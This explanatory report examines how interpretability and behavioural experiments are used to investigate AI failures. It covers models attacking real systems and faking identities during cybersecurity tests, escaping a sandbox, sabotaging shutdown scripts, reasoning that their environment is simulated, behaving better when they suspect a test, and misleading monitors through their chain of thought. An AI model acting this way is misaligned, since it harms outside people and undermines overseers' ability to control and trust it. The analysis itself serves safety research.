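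Even an accurate label can leave rival explanations open. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced models' weights with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the result. The label scores were often close to those for the trained models. A random network has learned nothing about medicine, but its activations still reflect which word it is processing, and a label can describe that accurately. The features became more abstract in later layers only in the trained models. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, found that most tests using known concepts did separate trained models from random ones.

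In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained model but forced the autoencoder's features to stay close to random directions. The average label score was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. A high label score is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has found something the model uses.

### Which assumptions do researchers state?

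An expert who uses patching has to assume that the patch didn't activate a dormant pathway. In May 2026, Lin and Liu, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined whether researchers state such assumptions, as economists normally do when they claim that one thing caused another. One person scored ten papers on four questions:

| Question | Result |
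|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and say what supports it? | None did both. Two made an explicit claim without naming its basis, and eight implied one. |
| Does the paper state the assumptions behind the claim? | None had a section for them. Six discussed them partly and four didn't state them. |
| Does it include a test that could prove an assumption wrong? | None did fully, three did partly and seven didn't. |
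| Does it treat a good score, such as a circuit's accuracy, as if that established the cause? | Five did, three did partly and two didn't. |

The two papers that avoided the last mistake were both about how these methods fail.

Lin and Liu chose the ten papers themselves, so the results don't show how common these omissions are. They also had two people score 30 papers. Again, none had a section on assumptions, and 19 to 26 treated a score as proof of a cause, depending on how strictly they resolved the scorers' disagreements. But the scorers saw only abstracts and basic details, where nobody would expect a separate section on assumptions. An unstated assumption may also be true. The audit is most useful as a list of questions to put to an expert.

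### When the disagreement would change the verdict

Some researchers accept several explanations if each one helps people predict and control the model. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued this in 2024 when defending their method against the dormant-pathway criticism. Méloux and colleagues consider this position reasonable if researchers say what an explanation is for. An engineer who wants to stop the unit errors could try silencing each expert's circuit and keep whichever fix works better on new notes.

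Joshi and colleagues reply that success on tested cases may not carry over to others. For example, an edit to information stored in a model can stop working when someone rephrases the question. This matters a lot for release decisions, because two explanations that agree on every test so far may predict different behaviour in an untried situation.

In the lawsuit, the disagreement matters if the two explanations point to different parties. A misread abbreviation suggests the developer is at fault, and a wrong medication list suggests the hospital is. Investigators can test the explanations by correcting only the list, then replacing only the abbreviation, and running the model many times on each version. If the error stops only when the list is corrected, the developer's expert is right about the source, even if the expert is wrong about the circuit. But if both experts agree that the model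 misread the abbreviation and disagree only about which neurons were responsible, the verdict would probably be the same.

Agreement between different methods can also narrow the possibilities. Suppose two explanations start out equally likely, and each method supports the right one 80% of the time. One result in favour of an explanation makes it 80% likely, and a second, independent result raises that to 94%. If the second method always repeats the first one's mistakes, the figure stays at 80%. Two methods that rely on the same autoencoder share its errors, and two silencing experiments can trigger the same backup. Editing the note and silencing a circuit have less in common, so their agreement is stronger evidence.

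Experts who use different methods may also reach conclusions that can't be directly compared. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network produced the same behaviour. A third team later found that both were partly right, but that their experiments differed too much for the results to be compared. The dosing experts could be in the same position if the abbreviation and the list both contributed, so investigators should also test a note with both corrected.

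Each side in a lawsuit also has a reason to choose the settings that help it. Mahale proposes that analysts list every defensible combination of settings in advance, run them all, and rely on a statement only if nearly all of them support it. None of the GPT-2 statements met even the loosest threshold, 80% agreement. The most common detailed statement had 41% support, and the best-supported simplified one had 73%. A court could at least ask both experts to agree on their settings before either sees a result.

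Researchers can measure how often a method is wrong by testing it where they already know the answer. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When every feature was equally common, one type of autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. When some were much rarer than others, as in real models, it recovered 43%, and three other types recovered 7–9%. All four reconstructed the activations about equally well in the second test, so this usual measure of quality did not reveal the missing features. An error rate from an easy benchmark may therefore be far too low for a real case. Chen and colleagues add that many benchmarks assume there is one correct circuit, so a method can score lower for finding another that works just as well.

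Researchers could build a more relevant benchmark for the dosing dispute by training 50 copies of the model to misread the abbreviation and another 50 to copy units from the medication list. The patient's expert would then diagnose each copy without knowing which fault it was trained to have. Suppose the expert blames the abbreviation in 45 of the first group and 20 of the second. That diagnosis is right in 45 of 65 cases, or 69%. If the planted faults resemble the real one and the two causes were equally likely to begin with, a 69% probability would meet the ordinary American civil standard, but probably not the one German courts usually apply.

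Sometimes no available test can separate the explanations, but a claimant may not need to choose between them. Suppose there is a 45% chance that the error came from the old prescriptions in the training data, a 45% chance that it came from later training, and a 10% chance that the hospital's software garbled the note. Neither training explanation is more likely than not, but if one developer did all the training, there is a 90% chance that the error came from its work. If a second company did the later training, the patient could lose against both companies, unless the court relaxed the usual requirement to show that each claim is more likely than not.

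## How the causes of real failures have been investigated

During a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

Anthropic has explained this incident twice, and partly retracted its first explanation in the second. In the six weeks between them, the company began testing the model's account of itself instead of accepting it.

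Anthropic published the first explanation on 30 July 2026, a week after it began searching its records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described the failures as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs a model during a test. It said the model believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems it reached were part of the exercise. If so, the main remedy would be to fix the test environment.

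Some of the evidence already fitted this badly. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if this were the real internet. It then dismissed this concern, partly because the systems' clocks correctly gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged the situation.

On 9 September, Anthropic revised its view, saying that the model's reasoning was biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated, and that the model had been reckless. It also regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

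### Evidence from the model's behaviour

Anthropic first tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the signs that it was on the real internet. Anthropic showed each piece of output that the model had received during the run to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly identified only 1% as real. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the other 27% was real.

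That gap overstates the bias. The copies hadn't read the earlier parts of the transcript, so they had less reason to start out assuming a simulation. They were also answering a direct question, whereas Anthropic searched the original run for remarks the model made unprompted.

Some scepticism about the signs was also reasonable. Suppose Anthropic's instructions justified 99% confidence in a simulation, and each sign of reality was ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. One sign would raise the probability of reality from 1% to only 9%. Two independent signs would raise it to about 50%, and three to 91%. Such signs are seldom fully independent in practice, but Mythos 5 saw far more than three and never seriously reconsidered.

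Anthropic also stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model decided to publish the package, it acknowledged this in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published, it almost never did, although evidence that the systems were real had been accumulating. It also admitted possible harm more often when told that the operators wouldn't read its answer (27%, against 13% otherwise). Anthropic doesn't consider that difference large, but the model had the same evidence about the internet in both conditions.

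None of this shows that the model's stated belief caused the attack. For that, Anthropic edited the transcript and resampled from points before the upload:

| Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|
| Add signs that the internet is real | The model said the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but went outside the exercise about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
| Add a line stating that the target is live on the public internet | The model never continued with the original upload, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do it |
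| Add a reminder of the limits of the exercise just before the next action | The model stopped in 90% of reruns |
| Add the same reminder three turns earlier | The model stopped in 40% of reruns |

The second row supports part of the July explanation, since Mythos 5 did hold back when it had no room for doubt. If a plain statement cuts the rate from around 45% to zero, the formula for the probability of necessity implies that nearly every attempt by that route depended on the lack of such a statement. A correct description of the test would probably have prevented the incident.

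The first row is worse for the model, because the model kept going even though it thought the target might be real. In one follow-up, it put the chance at 5%. When asked why it was proceeding anyway, it lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2% "or less" and carried on. Under the threshold formula, if attacking a real company is 99 times as bad as abandoning an exercise, the model should stop whenever the chance of a real target exceeds 1%. At 5% it should clearly have stopped. This argument relies on the model's stated estimates, so a court could find the behaviour reckless without first deciding what the model really believed.

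The last two rows suggest another cause. A reminder lost much of its effect after only three turns of the model's own activity, and Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model continues mainly because it has already started. The reruns can't fully separate momentum from the other causes because each one began partway through a transcript that already contained the model's earlier choices. Momentum may therefore have raised the rates in every row.

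### Evidence from inside the model

Anthropic then looked for signs that the model had doubts it did not express. It used the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. In sentences where the model called its environment simulated without hedging, the researchers looked for activations resembling those that come before words such as "probably" and "perhaps". They found them at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

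About 70% of the signals counted in the 11.6% figure would have appeared at the control rate anyway, so the figure alone could exaggerate the amount of hidden doubt. The remaining difference is small, and Anthropic published no margin of error for it. The positions all come from one transcript, and neighbouring words share much of their context, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated positions would.

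The second tool was the natural language autoencoder, whose verbaliser describes activations in words. The model explicitly referred to a simulation in 234 actions, and in 44 of these (19%) the descriptions contained a "this is real" signal. Anthropic counted only cases where the surrounding text neither used the word "real" nor questioned the simulation, which makes it less likely that the verbaliser was just repeating what the model had written.

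But the 19% has no comparison rate, so it is unclear how often the verbaliser would produce the same signal if the model were in a simulation and had no doubt that it was. Even rare errors could add up to a figure like this if investigators read enough activations per action. The word "real" is also ambiguous. One description said that a "real" payment page had loaded, which might mean only that the page worked. The obvious control is to read the model's activations in the same way during a sealed exercise with equally realistic services.

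Anthropic also looked for signs of rationalisation in the model's answers to questions about its actions, and found them in 103 of 2,430 answers that called the actions harmless. An answer counted only if at least ten of its words or word fragments showed the signal in at least three of five repeated readings. This should filter out stray errors, but not a consistent misreading. Anthropic acknowledges that a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may just summarise the text, because the model was writing arguments for continuing.

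Anthropic called the internal evidence inconclusive on its own and weakly suggestive that the model's statements didn't fully match its internal state. It trusted the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them, although the chain of thought had misled the company in July. The chain of thought also misled one of its automated monitors, which flagged about 1% of the run's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. But in September, Anthropic compared what the model wrote under different conditions, which is a much better use of the same material.

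In this incident, the behavioural experiments established what would have stopped the upload. The internal readings are relevant to whether the model was sincere, but that question remains open.

### Looking for a cause in training

Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause for this reasoning in Mythos 5. It searched records of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, and found mild forms of the same bias. For example, the model would decide that a shortcut was acceptable because the automatic tests wouldn't detect it. But this became less common over Mythos 5's training, falling from 3.4% of episodes early on to 2.0% late, which would be unlikely if training had steadily rewarded it.

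In about one training episode in 4,000, Mythos 5 justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by saying that its surroundings were simulated. Many of these episodes involved websites where a flaw had made the intended solution unavailable. The model was right that the websites were simulated. This harmless inference may have become dangerous because the model learned to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure, but that is only a hypothesis.

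Anthropic has better evidence about a few training tasks that it built but left out of the released Mythos 5. The tasks were impossible to complete properly and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of the model with these tasks and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

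The company now calls dropping the tasks a mistake that "likely did contribute" to the model's unusual misalignment. The main evidence for this is a later experiment that started from a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through reinforcement learning. That copy averaged 5.2 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better. The finished Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and a version trained from the same copy with a broader set of such tasks averaged 2.8.

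Because this experiment changed the training, it is stronger evidence than a search through old records, but it doesn't fully establish what caused the incident. The broader set wasn't the one Anthropic had dropped. The original two versions also differed in that the released one had been penalised for asking unnecessary questions. The scores came from 12 simulated scenarios rather than from the incident itself.

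Biased reasoning also can't be the whole reason Mythos 5 stood out. Claude Opus 4.7 had a slightly worse median score, 5 compared with 4. Yet in Anthropic's simulated version of the security test, Opus 4.7 took a severely harmful action in 22% of runs and Mythos 5 in 82%. Something else, perhaps persistence or greater ability, must explain much of that difference.

### Similar failures with different causes

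Anthropic found three other incidents in tests built by the same partner. In each, a Claude model attacked real systems, but the experiments suggest different explanations.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real, but assumed that the organisers had included it in the exercise. Anthropic reran the start of the attack with a record showing that the company had existed for years, and the model still engaged with the company's systems in about 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before. When a notice on the site said that access wasn't permitted, the rate fell to 23%, and most of that engagement was reading pages and data. A direct note from the operator cut the rate to zero. Opus 4.7's behaviour depended on permission rather than on whether the company was real, though it questioned whether it had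 permission in only 1.5% of reruns.

An unreleased research model broke into another company's systems, then recognised the company's name and stopped. In July, Anthropic found this encouraging because the newest of the three models had behaved best. Reruns in September suggested that the outcome had been lucky, since the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns from the same point. With a fictitious company name it never stopped, so recognising a real name was probably necessary for stopping but far from sufficient.

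The research model may also have lacked a way to abandon the task. When Anthropic told it that it could do so without penalty if the environment had failed, it always did within four turns of losing its original target. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up, but an error in the test software stopped it. It tried seven more times during the run. Anthropic hasn't studied this case in as much depth, but the failed exit is good evidence for an operational cause.

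The internal readings of the research model included a comparison group, unlike those of Mythos 5. When asked whether it would proceed if it knew that the target was real, the research model answered no 225 times out of 300, but it then continued anyway in 210 of those 225 answers. The verbaliser gave a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of the 210, and Anthropic found none in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. If that comparison group was just the other 15 answers, it was too small to show much, because there would be a 48% chance of finding no signs in 15 answers even if the true rate were the same in both groups.

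### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar failure in July 2026, but according to its *Incident Report*, it had given the models internet access deliberately, for a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

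Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. Faulty instructions explain part of this, because in some runs they forbade the only workable route. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But AISI found that the agent also went out of bounds in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. An impossible task may therefore have been a but-for cause in some runs, but not in all of them.

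Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, investigated the model's part in the failure. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation.

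After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But with all 16 edits, it still attacked in every observed run. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it attacked in 3 of 25 runs, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Missing information can't explain those three attacks, because the model had been explicitly instructed not to attack.

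Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, this mismatch between answers and actions was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was engaged in "motivated reasoning". It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, even though many human programmers also use such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument like this one. Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model tested, including less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain the pattern. Every such argument also favoured the conclusion that let the model continue.

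That last point is weaker than it seems. Because the maintainer was real, there were sound arguments for that conclusion, and we would expect most of the bad arguments to be for the opposite one, whatever the model's motive. A better test would make the convenient conclusion true. If Mythos 5 still argued badly for the answer that let it finish the task, the evidence of motivated reasoning would be much stronger.

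Anthropic and AISI reached similar conclusions about Mythos 5, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two fully independent teams would be, because they discussed their findings during the work. Both also relied heavily on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions. AISI acknowledges that it has no clear way to verify a model's statements about itself. It also says that chain-of-thought analysis was crucial to understanding the incident.

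### Why did newer models behave better?

Both organisations then tested other models in simulations and found that Anthropic's later models behaved much better than Mythos 5. Their rates differ because they measured different things:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider (AISI) | Took any severely harmful action, such as faking an identity (Anthropic, September) |
|---|---|---|
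| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

A developer who wanted to show that Mythos 5.1 was safe would quote the 0.3%, and a critic would quote the 33%. Anthropic's figure covers more kinds of action, and its automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the model would do this in ordinary use.

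XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic's October assessment suggested better alignment training may be part of why the newer models improved. Järviniemi and colleagues were more doubtful, because the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, which might be why they held back. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of its runs.

A model that thinks its alignment is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, but one that thinks its environment is fake may behave worse. In the September simulations, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after saying that their environment was fake, which it was. Investigators can't correct for both errors by counting how often a model mentions a test, because they need to know which kind of test it has in mind.

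Both explanations of the improvement fit the results, and neither organisation has evidence that distinguishes between them. In Anthropic's training experiment, extra tasks reduced biased reasoning in its simulations, but the extra training might also have made the model better at spotting simulations. AISI lacked the information about training it needed to be confident of a cause.

To get evidence from inside the model, investigators could suppress Opus 5's suspicion that it was being tested, using the same controls as in the investigation of Mythos 5's refusal over the "breach manual". If Opus 5's rate stayed near 1%, better training would become the more likely explanation for the improvement. If it rose a long way towards Mythos 5's 60%, much of the improvement probably came from recognising the test.

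Newer models don't always behave better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made such attacks more often than its predecessors. In the later comparison by Järviniemi and colleagues, it tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, compared with 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The difference may partly reflect ability, since GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles when it didn't complete an attack. GPT-6 Astra also said in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so the 32% rate may not apply to real systems.

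### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models then accessed the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records.

An open connection can't explain the escape, because the models had to break through a barrier first. Anthropic tested one possible explanation, reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward for a task without doing what the designers wanted. It built a simplified simulation in which the only way to succeed was to attack a fake Hugging Face. None of Anthropic's eight production models attacked it. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to be more willing to reward hack did so in 38% of runs.

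The experiment supports the claim that training a model to reward hack can make it willing to carry out an attack of this kind, but it provides little evidence about what caused the original incident. The models in the two cases came from different companies and had different training. Anthropic deliberately made the simulated break-in easy, to measure willingness rather than skill, and left notes from other agents explaining how to attack. The zero for production models should also be interpreted cautiously, because one of them, Mythos 5, had attacked real systems in another test.

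To establish the cause, an investigator would need OpenAI's full transcripts, the exact models, and some knowledge of how OpenAI trained them. Outsiders seldom get all three. AISI could rerun Mythos 5 and read its full reasoning, but it lacked details of the model's training. AISI and Anthropic also agreed that only a few researchers on each side would see unredacted transcripts, while a larger group could review the redacted versions.

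Anthropic has agreed to broader terms for a review of its four incidents by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement lasted eight weeks. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as it needed, but any extension required both sides to agree, so Anthropic could still refuse one.

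### Misaligned or mistaken?

Investigating the causes of such failures is called model forensics. Its central question is whether a model that did something harmful was misaligned or made a mistake. An aligned model can still do harm if its instructions are confusing or someone has given it false information. A useful first test is therefore to clarify the instructions or correct the information and see whether the behaviour stops.

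A dispute over why some AI models sabotaged a shutdown script shows how well such investigations can work. In 2025, Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models then sabotaged the script, which looked to many people like self-preservation. But Palisade had given the models conflicting instructions, telling them both to keep working until the problems ran out and to allow the shutdown.

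In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro had sabotaged a shutdown. They read the model's reasoning and found that it was mainly trying to finish the problems it had been given. When they rewrote the instructions to say that allowing the shutdown took priority, the sabotage disappeared, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time. The prompt edit settled the question for that set-up without any need to examine the models' activations.

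Ambiguous wording in the instructions explained the first results on models resisting shutdown, but it doesn't explain every case. Palisade later reported that some models, including Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown even when the instructions explicitly told them not to interfere.

By this test, Opus 4.7 looks closer to mistaken, since a clear note from the operator ended its attack on the real company. Mythos 5 looks more misaligned, because it sometimes attacked in AISI's simulation despite an instruction not to. But the categories overlap. Opus 4.7 made its mistake partly because it hardly ever asked whether it had permission, and Mythos 5's false belief came from biased reasoning. A developer who argues that its model was merely mistaken should also expect to be asked why the model made that mistake and not the opposite one.

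## Whether looking inside can show that a model is safe

After a failure, investigators know what they are trying to explain. A developer that has to show its model is safe before release must rule out behaviour that nobody has seen and that may not exist. It could use interpretability to argue as follows:

1. If a model has a dangerous disposition, its internal computations contain traces of it.
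2. The developer's tools detect such traces, and experiments have measured how often they miss one.
3. The developer searched this model and found none.
4. The model therefore probably has no dangerous disposition.

Anthropic has already used a broader version of this argument, which also draws on tests of behaviour. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic concluded in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk from misalignment. It argued that its assessment would probably have revealed the problem if the model were "coherently misaligned", which roughly means consistently pursuing a goal its developer doesn't want.

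### Does a dangerous disposition leave traces?

In one sense, looking inside a model must be able to show whether it is safe, because whatever makes it behave badly has to be somewhere in the calculation that produces its output. Anthropic's August 2026 definition, quoted by the commentator Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also describes misalignment as a property of a specific computation. The computation is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it, and if it could plausibly influence the output.

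But under the same definition, people may be unable to observe the computation. A disposition can also be inactive when someone searches for it. Suppose someone has tampered with the training data so that a coding model inserts security holes whenever it sees a certain phrase. Until the phrase appears, the model's activations may look ordinary. In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic expected planted behaviours like this to be especially difficult to catch. A developer could compare the model with a version from before the tampering, much as OpenAI's researchers did when they found the "toxic persona" feature. But the developer would still need prompts that bring out the difference.

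Some models may also be dangerous without having a hidden aim. Mythos 5 attacked real systems partly because it reasoned badly about whether they were real, so a search for secret goals could have correctly found none. Mowshowitz cites a related point from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, that an AI which carelessly sets up other AI agents could do harm without being misaligned under Anthropic's definition. Even a perfect search that finds nothing therefore shows only that the model lacks the dispositions someone searched for.

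### How often do auditors find a planted fault?

Researchers measure how often their tools miss a fault by planting one in a model and asking other people to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Samuel Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test on the model that puts chocolate in recipes, which had also been trained not to reveal the objective behind this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had its weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find it.

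This is good evidence for giving auditors more access, but it doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed. The successful teams also used unusual prompts and searched the training data. Without that data, the automated auditor that used natural language autoencoders usually failed to find the same motive. There was also only one fault for the four teams to find, so their success rate is weak evidence about other faults.

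Anthropic's February report describes three later exercises. The last column of the table below gives the highest miss rate reasonably consistent with each result. If the true miss rate were any higher, a result this good would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Models with planted faults | How the auditors worked | Faulty models found | Miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 with instructions to behave oddly | Automated tests of behaviour | 7 of 10 | 61% |
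| Claude Sonnet 4, trained to be subtly misaligned | Automated tests of behaviour, then a brief human review | 4 of 4 | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained to sabotage Anthropic | A person working with an automated auditor | 3 of 3 | 63% |

The perfect scores need qualifying. The Sonnet 4 review also found concerning behaviour, though less of it, in all four models used for comparison. Nobody had trained the Sonnet 4.5 saboteurs to conceal what they were doing. The auditors also correctly cleared two harmless models, but two is far too few to establish a false-alarm rate. Anthropic says the chocolate model was the only one in these exercises that it had extensively optimised to be hard to catch.

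These exercises mostly tested audits of behaviour, so they don't supply the miss rate that an argument from interpretability needs. We can still work out how low that rate would have to be. By Bayes' theorem,

odds of a fault after a clean result = odds before × miss rate / (1 − false-alarm rate)

Suppose 10% of models like this one have the fault, and the tool never raises a false alarm:

| Miss rate | Chance of a fault after a clean result |
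|---|---|
| 85% | 8.6% |
| 30% | 3.2% |
| 9% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 0.1% |

If an auditor misses 85% of faults, as the automated auditor did on the chocolate model, its failure to find a fault barely changes the odds that the model has one. A regulator that blocks any model with more than a 1% chance of the fault would need a tool that misses it no more than about one time in eleven.

### Why it is easier to find a fault than to rule one out

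A single wrong dose proves that a model can get doses wrong, but no number of correct doses proves that it can't. If the model fails in a fraction p of cases, the probability that n independent trials all go well is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model's failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, which is about e^(−pn) when p is small. Statisticians usually ask how large p could be before that chance falls to 5%. The answer is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%.

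An upper limit of 1% on the failure rate may be reassuring for a model that drafts emails. In a hospital system that prescribes 10,000 doses a month, a 1% failure rate would mean 100 wrong doses. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

The same calculation applies to the auditors. To show with 95% confidence that a tool misses fewer than one fault in eleven, researchers would have to plant faults in 32 models and find every one. The planted faults would also have to be about as hard to find as natural ones, and nobody knows whether they are.

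Even the limit of 3/n holds only if the trials resemble real use. Testing a model on 300 typed notes shows little about how it handles handwritten ones, and an update to the model can make the results outdated. The assumption fails completely if a model behaves well because it detects a test. Such a model could pass a million tests it detects and still cause harm in 5% of real cases.

Failures can also go unnoticed after they happen. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's first search covered roughly 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed some other transcripts in which the model had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second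 search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. It is much better evidence that there were no others, although it would miss any incident that left no signs of internet access for the scan to detect.

### Can researchers stop a model from recognising a test?

Interpretability may help most by making behavioural tests harder to fool. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic found directions in the model's activations associated with suspecting a test. When researchers suppressed those directions and reran tests of harmful behaviour, the model misbehaved more often in some of them. Its good behaviour therefore depended partly on suspecting a test, though Anthropic still described Sonnet 4.5 as the company's most aligned model so far.

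By February 2026, Anthropic was running most of its important tests of Opus 4.6 both with and without this kind of suppression. Comparing the two results is more useful than having either alone, because if harmful behaviour is equally rare in both, it is less likely that the model behaved well only because it was being tested.

If a model still behaves well after researchers suppress its suspicion that it is being tested, it is less likely to be behaving well only because of the test. This isn't certain, because the edit might not remove the suspicion. In a 2025 experiment, Tim Hua and colleagues tried the method on a model they had trained to add notes called type hints to its code only when it thought it was being evaluated. Suppressing its sense of being evaluated made it write code as it would in real use, even when the prompt indicated a test. This shows that the method can work, but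 not that it works on a model that represents its suspicions in several ways, or in a way that researchers' tools miss, as Anthropic's autoencoders missed Mythos 5's awareness of being graded.

### Nanda's argument

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, objected more generally that current tools leave too much of a model unexplained for researchers to conclude that something isn't there. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly, and deception might be in the part they leave out. It might also be spread across many ordinary mechanisms, with no single "deception" feature. He also doubted that the tools would keep working on much more capable models.

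Nanda didn't think behavioural tests were reliable either, because a capable deceiver could learn to pass them. He recommended using interpretability as one of several layers of protection. How much another layer helps depends on how often it misses faults and whether it misses the same ones as the other layers.

If the earlier model has a 10% chance of a fault, a behavioural audit that misses 30% of faults and finds nothing lowers that chance to 3.2%. If an internal audit that misses 85% of faults also finds nothing, the chance falls only to 2.8%, assuming the two audits' mistakes are independent. If the internal audit missed only 30%, the chance would fall to 1%. But if both audits missed exactly the same faults, the second would add nothing. This is a reason to value internal methods that work differently from behavioural tests, even if they aren't the most accurate available.

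Nanda arguably sets too high a standard, since a developer rarely has to rule out deception with certainty. If a regulator accepts a 3% risk, a tool that sometimes misses deception may be enough. But the developer still needs to know how often it does, and the auditing experiments are too small to show that.

### Where internal evidence fits in a safety case

Developers combine their evidence in a safety case. It starts with an overall claim, such as "this model won't sabotage our research", and divides it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. A good safety case also sets out what would defeat each claim.

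In October 2025, Anthropic published an early attempt, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that the risk from the company's released models acting on their own was "very low, but not fully negligible". The team had previously written detailed safety cases for hypothetical future models. In a talk on this work, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the speaker said that the team's focus changed dramatically because it had to establish exactly what security and interpretability evidence existed for current models.

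Anthropic's February 2026 report shows how small a part the internal evidence played. It claims that Opus 4.6 has no dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and that it almost certainly couldn't have hidden such goals from the assessment. Anthropic says it doesn't understand its models' internal states well enough to settle this by studying the model alone. It compares the problem to judging people, since neuroscience can't rule out deception either, and relies mainly on signs that Opus 4.6 would be bad at hiding things:

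- **Mistakes.** The model sometimes got dates wrong or deleted files by accident, even on types of task Anthropic had trained it heavily to do well. A model this unreliable would probably slip up if it had to conceal a goal across many tests.
- **Failed sabotage.** When researchers told it to complete a secret side task while appearing to do only its main job, it succeeded 18% of the time if a monitor could read its reasoning.
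- **Readable reasoning.** Replacing its written reasoning with a paraphrase didn't make it worse at maths, which suggests that the reasoning contained no hidden code.

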